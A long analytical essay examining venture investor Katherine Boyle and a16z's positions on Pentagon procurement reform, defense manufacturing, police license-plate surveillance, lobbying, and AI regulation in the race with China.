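Madeline Hart, who works at Palantir, offers a better test in Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform*. She estimates that only about a fifth of each year's contract money is free for new purchases. Commercial products made up 19 percent of all spending in fiscal 2025, hardly more than in 2012. To raise that share to 24 percent in one year, the Pentagon would have to spend 63 percent of its new money on commercial products, up from 38.5 percent. So even a very successful reform would change the totals only slightly at first.

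Hart's figures end in September 2025, too early to test the overhaul Hegseth announced that November. He told buyers to put commercial products first, even if a bid misses some requirements. The plan also promised longer contracts for munitions, according to the law firm Steptoe. Much of the plan matched Boyle's list, and TBPN Digest's *Hegseth's defense acquisition reform is Christmas come early for defense tech startups* (2025) recounts that she was delighted.

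A year later the results are mixed. The Reagan Institute raised the Pentagon's grade from D+ to B- for how clearly it tells companies what it wants, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Policy Reforms Boost Innovation Base, Report Finds*. But one of the main points of the reform was to let the managers of program groups make trade-offs by themselves, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on December 3, 2026, says the armed services are hesitant to allow this.

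The average time to deliver a major weapon has meanwhile risen to more than 12 years, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Most of those programs began long before the overhaul, so it would be fairer to judge the overhaul by whether companies that passed a test in 2026 get production contracts sooner than those that passed one in 2022.

### The case for buying slowly

Officials built the old system to prevent cost overruns and contractor failures, according to a history summarized by the Naval Postgraduate School (2026). Margaret Mullins, a former Pentagon adviser, defends part of that purpose in *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* (2026). She names Boyle among the investors and founders whose remedies she thinks Washington has already tried. In the 1990s Congress cut military-specific rules and told the Pentagon to prefer commercial technology.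 Over roughly the same decade the procurement workforce shrank by half, leaving fewer people to manage more complicated contracts.

The two changes happened together, so the decade doesn't prove that deregulation fails by itself. But it is a good argument against loosening the rules without hiring people who can judge what companies offer. Boyle wants better incentives for procurement staff, while Mullins wants more staff with better training. The Pentagon could do both.

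They disagree more sharply about price. Mullins warns that if newcomers report less cost data, the Pentagon will lose the information it needs to spot overcharging. In 2019 its inspector general found that TransDigm, which makes aircraft parts, had earned excess profits on 46 of the 47 parts examined. Cost data matters much more when the Pentagon depends on one supplier than when several companies make similar drones and competition can hold prices down. The Pentagon might come to depend on one supplier if it followed Boyle's advice to concentrate its orders.

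GAO's evidence on testing partly supports Boyle's argument. Of 40 programs that entered a fast-track process between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology, which slowed them down. GAO wants programs to begin with technology that already works. A startup that has finished its product with private money could meet that standard, provided someone outside the company checks that the product works.

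### Factories and Hadrian

Ulevitch and colleagues write that "production is deterrence" and warn that some key munitions would run out within a week of war with a major power. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the war with Iran was rapidly depleting American missiles and interceptors, and that Hegseth had told executives their companies would be critical to restocking.

Hadrian, where Boyle is a director, makes precision metal parts for rockets, aircraft and weapons. Small machine shops have traditionally done much of this work, and many of their owners are close to retirement. Hadrian's software plans how machines cut and inspect each part, so the company can hire people with no machining experience and, it says, train them in about a month. The supply of parts matters for security because one missing part can stop a whole missile production line. Senator Tim Sheehy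 and Boyle (2025) say in their op-ed *US could lose next major war due to Pentagon’s ‘broken’ acquisition system* that some critical components have only one or two suppliers.

Hadrian has commercial space customers, but much of its demand comes directly or indirectly from the government. In January 2026 the Navy announced that it would put about $900 million into a Hadrian factory in Alabama for submarine parts, alongside a larger sum of private money. This is a sensible use of public funds, since private investors have little reason to build spare capacity for a war that may never come. But it doesn't fit well with the 2025 essay's claim that "free markets always outperform central planning". The op-ed credits "free market mavericks" with America's production in the Second World War, but the federal government paid for most of the new factories.

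Boyle's case for factories also conflicts with her case for flexible buying. Factory owners want ten-year orders, while an army that learns from Ukraine wants to change its drones every few months. Drone makers already face this problem with the US Army, whose small, frequent purchases make future demand hard to predict, according to a Defense One report summarized by the Naval Postgraduate School. Hadrian has a partial answer, because a plant that makes parts for many products, unlike one built around a single missile, can switch when a product becomes obsolete.

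### Flock Safety and police surveillance

The Information reported that Boyle left General Catalyst for a16z because General Catalyst would not invest in Flock Safety. In March 2025 a16z led a $275 million round that valued Flock at $7.5 billion.

A Flock camera photographs the back of each passing car. Software reads the license plate, records the make and color, and checks the plate against lists of stolen cars and wanted people. If it finds a match, it alerts the police within seconds. Officers can also search past sightings, which Flock keeps for 30 days by default. Many departments let police elsewhere in the country search their records too.

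In 2024 Flock said its cameras help solve about 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. One of the academics who oversaw the research behind that figure later told 404 Media that he had concerns about the data. There is less independent evidence, and it is less favorable. In a randomized trial in two Virginia jurisdictions, published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues found that patrols with plate readers didn't reduce crime at the places they visited. Those readers were on police cars, though, and a dense network of fixed cameras may do better, particularly at solving crimes.

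In 2023, police in Española, New Mexico, held a 21-year-old woman and her 12-year-old sister at gunpoint after a Flock camera misread one digit of their license plate. An officer who checked the photograph first would have seen the mistake.

Misuse is harder to prevent. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock more than 200 times to track his former girlfriend and her new partner. In 2025, reporters at 404 Media found that local police around the country were running searches for immigration enforcement, and an Illinois audit found that Flock had let federal border agents see the state's data despite a state law restricting such use. Flock then paused its pilot programs with federal agencies. To its credit, Flock logs every search, and the reporters used those logs to find the immigration cases, but logs reveal abuse only after it happens and only if someone reads them.

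Boyle likes public-safety companies that begin by selling to consumers, and Flock's first customers were neighborhood associations. This route avoids slow police procurement, but it also lets a camera network spread before a city council has debated it. Most of the people the cameras photograph are not Flock's customers, so strong sales don't show that those people accept the network.

### Access to Washington

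Every year a16z brings its companies and the government together at the American Dynamism Summit in Washington. Green reported in The New Yorker that Vice President JD Vance spoke there in March 2025 and received a standing ovation from an audience that included members of Congress, founders, investors and Defense Department officials. Boyle often interviews the guests, including Karp in 2026. At the 2024 summit she interviewed two members of the House committee on China, one from each party, in a session published as *The China Threat* (Boyle, 2024).

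She has known Vance since he worked at Mithril Capital, one of Peter Thiel's investment firms, and she hosted a party for his memoir *Hillbilly Elegy* in 2016. She later told The New Yorker that few other people held such views about technology at the time.

The Hill and Valley Forum, another annual meeting of technology executives and lawmakers, has different organizers. Jacob Helberg, Christian Garrett and Delian Asparouhov founded it, and Helberg later became a senior State Department official.

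The firm also employs specialists in the armed services and in government contracting to help its companies, according to TBPN Digest's *Katherine Boyle on the Army's transformation initiative* (2025). Scott Kupor, the firm's former managing partner, became head of the federal government's personnel agency in 2025.

Critics such as Hartung and Freeman are right to see a conflict of interest here, though none of this proves that any contract was improper, and the older contractors have lobbied Washington for decades. Boyle's proposal to give five companies $20 million each illustrates the conflict. She said such a contract would help the winner raise more private capital, because investors would see the Pentagon's interest. An early shareholder could therefore gain far more from the order than the company earns by filling it.

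The usual reply is that investors should back what they believe in. Boyle argued for Anduril in 2017, when many in Silicon Valley avoided weapons, so it is hard to accuse her of inventing her beliefs to suit her portfolio. But a sincere investor can still overrate her own companies. The best protection is for officials with no stake in the result to test rival products side by side. Boyle endorsed part of this in 2022, when she said the Pentagon should describe a problem, open it to many companies and see which can solve it.

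## The race with China and the case against restrictive AI regulation

Boyle has said far less about regulating AI than about arming the military. She warns in general terms that a fearful America will lose to China. The detailed case against particular AI laws comes from her firm, a16z, and she may not share all of its arguments.

### What Boyle herself has said

In her November 2023 speech, Boyle said America loses when its people stop exporting innovation to the world and "cede that role to China, or to global consortiums of dunces." She named no law and never mentioned AI. Her phrase "doomer memes" referred to nihilism and to Americans who no longer think life has meaning, not to people who worry about AI, who are also commonly called "doomers." She came closer to regulatory policy when she complained that old companies become too big to fail and squash the little ones.

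In the session on China that a16z published in March 2024, Boyle interviewed Representatives Mike Gallagher and Jake Auchincloss. She asked about Taiwan, chips, cyberattacks and how technology companies should deal with China, but not about rules for AI. Gallagher, a Republican, wanted to stop more American money from reaching Chinese technology companies. Auchincloss, a Democrat, thought 90 percent of the questions that matter are about America, such as whether its 15-year-olds can do math. He also worried that protecting "strategic" industries from China becomes "an excuse for lobbying", because every industry then tells Congress that it is strategic.

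That warning also applies to a16z. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023) reports his claim that these conversations change once someone brings up China.

Boyle has publicly signaled her views on AI rules most clearly by praising Vice President Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris, in which he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. She told Fox News Radio that it would go down as one of the most important technology speeches ever. But she considered his promise that AI would not replace American workers the most important part.

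Rogers and Boyle (2026), *Sarah Rogers*, is a conversation between Boyle and Rogers, a State Department official. In its description, a16z says they covered "the risks of censorship and overregulation" and credits Rogers with the call for "AI with a Western soul". Boyle doesn't appear to have taken a public position on California's AI safety bills, the EU AI Act or preemption (a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject).

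### What a16z wants

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, the firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), call bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, or "Little Tech". They argue that America's technology, economy and military strengthen one another and that startups lead in technology, so large companies weaken the whole country when they use regulation to keep new competitors out. They promised to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party.

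a16z's slogan on AI is "regulate use, not development". Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, argues in the firm's 2025 podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that government should act against people who use AI to break consumer protection, civil rights or criminal law, but should not regulate how models are built. He complains that almost everyone hears this as a call for no regulation at all.

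Perault is right that this approach would leave government plenty to do. It works reasonably well for fraud or discrimination, where a victim can usually find someone to sue, but badly when the harm is enormous or the culprit is hard to trace. If a terrorist uses an open model, which anyone can download, to help make a pathogen, a prosecution comes too late for the victims, and the developer can't recall the copies. Supporters of rules on development mostly have such cases in mind.

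Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, dismissed those cases as largely science fiction when he attacked SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable models. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, also objected that developers would have to prove their models could never do serious harm and could go to jail for misleading the regulator. He called the bill "asymmetric warfare against ourselves". The legislature then softened it, and the version passed that August required reasonable care and dropped the new agency and the perjury provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

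The firm also wants Congress to set national rules for AI development that override conflicting state laws. It argues that a startup shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules, which is sensible as long as Congress passes national rules.

In August 2025 a16z helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. The PAC said it raised $125 million that year for the 2026 midterms. Many of its early ads didn't mention AI, so its wins and losses are a poor guide to what voters think of its policies. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at a16z, says opponents in the effective altruism movement have spent far more over ten years to make people fear AI, though he gives no figure.

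The campaign's record in Congress has been poor so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Even some conservatives welcomed the moratorium's defeat, and a column in The Blaze, *The new arms race is AI and America's kids are losing*, said it had "thankfully" failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he can't repeal them by himself. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) described three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier models, the most capable models of their time. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

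### A drone startup and three AI laws

McCune asks how five people in a garage could follow rules written for a company with a thousand compliance staff, which is a fair question to ask about any particular law.

Suppose a ten-person company in California adapts an open model so that a drone can recognize vehicles and pick a route when its radio link fails. The model has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and its original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or small pieces of data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

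6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

The startup then spends about $40,000 to rent 64 chips for ten days and adds roughly 2 × 10²² operations of its own.

| Law | Whom it covers | The startup's duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed but vetoed | Developers who train a model with over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, or fine-tune one with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing over $10 million | None |
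| SB 53, California's 2025 law | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | None |
| EU AI Act, if it sells only to armed forces | The act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes | None |
| EU AI Act, if it also sells to civilian border guards | Makers of "high-risk" systems, including those that detect people at borders | Risk management, documentation, logging and human oversight |

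The startup is far below both California thresholds, which require about 140 times the computing used to train the model it adapts. Under EU guidelines, it would take on the duties of a general-purpose model's developer only if its changes used more than a third of the original computing, but they used about 3 percent. The European rules would be a real burden if the startup sold to border guards, but those rules regulate use, which a16z says it accepts.

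Midha predicted that SB 1047's threshold would soon cover small developers, because computing gets cheaper and algorithms get more efficient. This is partly wrong, because a more efficient model needs fewer operations and is therefore less likely to reach the threshold. Cheaper computing would let more companies reach 10²⁶ operations, but the bill applied only to models that also cost over $100 million to train, so it would not cover models that fell below that cost.

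A better argument for a16z's side is that SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for taking care over versions that other people had cheaply modified. A large company might then have stopped releasing its best open models, leaving the drone startup with worse ones to build on. SB 53 gives developers much less reason to withhold their models, because it mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

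Other rules would trouble this startup much more, and anyone who wants to help defense startups could begin with those. They include aviation limits on flying beyond the operator's sight and the budget calendar that can bankrupt a Pentagon supplier. Gallagher told Boyle that American arms-export rules, which stop companies from sharing their best technology even with Britain and Australia, were "a huge own goal".

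### Would slower American labs mean that China wins?

McCune compares AI to nuclear power. He says America has built only two or three new plants in the 50 years since it created its nuclear regulators, and that if it had treated AI the same way, "We lose to China." In 2025, Perault said that few people still wanted to require a license to build AI. But one of the bills Transformer describes, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would now require approval before an advanced model is released, which makes McCune's comparison more relevant than when he made it.

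A rule would give China the lead only if it slowed American developers by more than their margin while Chinese developers kept going at the same speed. The size of that margin depends on what one measures. Ben Horowitz said on a podcast by the think tank ITIF (2022) that American companies were far ahead of China in most technical fields, and that the problem was getting their technology into government. Four years later, a16z said in *American Dynamism Summit 2026* that China led in 57 of 64 critical technologies.

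The second figure matches the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's count of each country's share of the most-cited research papers. That count measures research and is weak evidence of who has the best products or weapons. America lost this lead over roughly the two decades before 2024, when it had almost no laws on AI, so strict AI laws can't be the cause.

America is still ahead in AI models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. China now makes the best open models, but they remain some months behind the strongest American models.

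A disclosure law like SB 53 is very unlikely to use up the seven-month lead, but a mandatory wait could. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If China didn't slow down too, one wait would use up two or three months of the lead, and three would use up six to nine months, or about all of it.

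If American labs waited, Chinese developers might slow down a little, because they learn from American models and would have less to copy. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fake accounts to train their systems on Claude's answers. But it would be reckless to rely on this slowdown, since a Chinese lab that caught up could keep advancing on its own.

China also has its own restrictive rules. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public, yet they have stayed within months of the frontier. Their main handicap is hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. So the American lead rests partly on export controls, a form of regulation that costs American chipmakers sales. Trump's decision in December 2025 to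 let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China probably helped Chinese labs more than any American state's safety law has.

The other difficulty for the race argument is that some people at the competing AI companies want to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei's November plan would put government evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training, though he opposes a general pause.

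David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers, while a new company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for them before it had any revenue. But the plan would also delay Anthropic's own products, which makes a self-interested motive less likely, and its rules are for frontier labs, not small drone startups. Perault answers that a16z wants many companies competing at the frontier, and the firm dislikes any rule that assumes there will only ever be five. The firm also has a financial stake in the frontier, having invested in OpenAI and Musk's xAI.

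The case for pacing would be much stronger with an agreement that China could not secretly break. Inspectors could verify such an agreement more easily than they could count autonomous drones, because training a frontier model takes enormous data centers that are hard to hide. Without an agreement, a16z is right that a long American delay is dangerous, but it would need a different argument against rules that cause delays of days or weeks.

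### The family against the state

Boyle's dislike of regulation comes from more than concern about China. On February 24, 2025, she spoke at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, and Tablet magazine later published the speech as "The Great Tech-Family Alliance". RealClearBooks' *The Great Tech-Family Alliance* (2025) reprints the opening, in which she welcomes a new administration that celebrates technology after "years of denigration by Washington".

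Her central claim was that "All of history is a war between the family and the state." Authoritarian governments attack the family first, she said, because it is a rival source of authority. She accused large technology companies of serving a censorship apparatus during the pandemic. She argued that the industry should now side with the family, which she called the greatest decentralized authority. Technology could help, she said, by letting parents work from home, making education cheaper and spreading a culture that values children.

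She proposed AI-powered "infinitely patient and extremely knowledgeable tutors for every child". She cited Benjamin Bloom's 1984 research, in which the average student with a personal tutor did better than about 98 percent of students in an ordinary class. Later studies have found much smaller gains. Andre Nickow and colleagues' 2020 review of tutoring trials implies that the average tutored student does better than about 64 percent of the comparison group, which is still very good for a school program.

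Those tutors were people. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with chatbots among nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Students who practiced math with an ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse on a later exam, taken without it, than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers mostly avoided the harm. A good AI tutor may well be possible, but parents can't easily tell which kind they are buying, which is a reason for someone to test these products.

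Christine Rosen, a critic of technology's effects on social life, disagrees with Boyle about what harms American families. In The New Atlantis' *Look at what technologists do, not what they say*, she argues that they suffer less from state coercion than from an unregulated market in harmful products. Boyle had praised the craft marketplace Etsy as a way for mothers to earn money at home, but Rosen replies that the average seller there makes less than $3,000 a year. She also points to a16z's investment in Roblox, a gaming platform where almost half the users are 13 or younger.

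Boyle had partly anticipated this. When the journal's editor asked her on stage whether technology had been the villain, she replied that critics worry too much about digital innovation, now especially AI, and should worry more about biological innovation, according to The New Atlantis. Rosen also worries about biological innovation, since she condemns companies that screen embryos, but its dangers don't reduce those of digital technology.

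Patrick Deneen, a political theorist at Notre Dame who also replied to the speech, had already challenged its main contrast in his 2018 book *Why Liberalism Failed*. He argued that the state and the market grow together, and that both loosen people's ties to family and place. If he is right, allying with technology companies against the state exposes the family to a second threat. Boyle's own history partly supports him, because she says the family began to weaken when industry pulled parents out of the home and into factories.

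The journalist Gil Duran is much harsher in The Nerd Reich's *Tech Elites vs. Government*. He says Boyle treats democratic government as if it were dictatorship and leaves out what it did for families, such as child labor laws and the GI Bill. He adds that the federal government funded the early internet, whose decentralization she admires, and that the main opponents of remote work are employers, including Musk. These are good points, but his claim that she wants technology companies to govern goes further than the passages he quotes, which are about choosing allies.

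By summer 2026, *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, an essay in The New Atlantis, had declared the partnership dead and blamed AI. It mainly objects that the administration keeps trying to stop states from restraining AI, always in the name of beating China, while nobody can say what people who lose their jobs to AI should do instead. This is awkward for Boyle, who had singled out Vance's promise to workers.

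Other conservatives are also unhappy. Senator Josh Hawley told Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and "the party of the covenant", according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller writes in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference* that many conservative leaders in Congress and the executive branch have voiced serious concerns. The alliance may recover if AI visibly helps families, but for now the two sides want opposite things from the government.

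### Distrusting the regulator, arming the customer

Boyle calls the state the family's enemy and invests in companies that sell missiles to the state. Duran, in *Andreessen VC Pushes ‘American Dynamism’ Agenda*, sees this as a plain contradiction.

Boyle's best answer would be that defense is the one job families can't do for themselves. A person can want the government to have excellent missiles and no say over what parents teach their children. The US Constitution similarly provides for an army and limits what the government may do to citizens. Boyle also said in the speech that "states grow stronger in war while families are literally destroyed". If the weapons she supports do deter war, arming the state protects families and removes the state's best excuse to grow.

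This answer works for a missile aimed at a foreign fleet, but not for Flock's license-plate cameras, which give the state more power over people at home, or for AI that can search everyone's records. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also showed that the government can punish a supplier that refuses one use of its product, so the customer and the regulator are less separate than this answer requires.

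Boyle's distrust of the state gives her good reason to want strict laws on how it uses AI, such as a warrant requirement for searching past license plate sightings or a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. Those laws would regulate use, not development, so a16z could support them without giving up its slogan, and they would not set America back in a race with China. Boyle has not made them a prominent part of her case.
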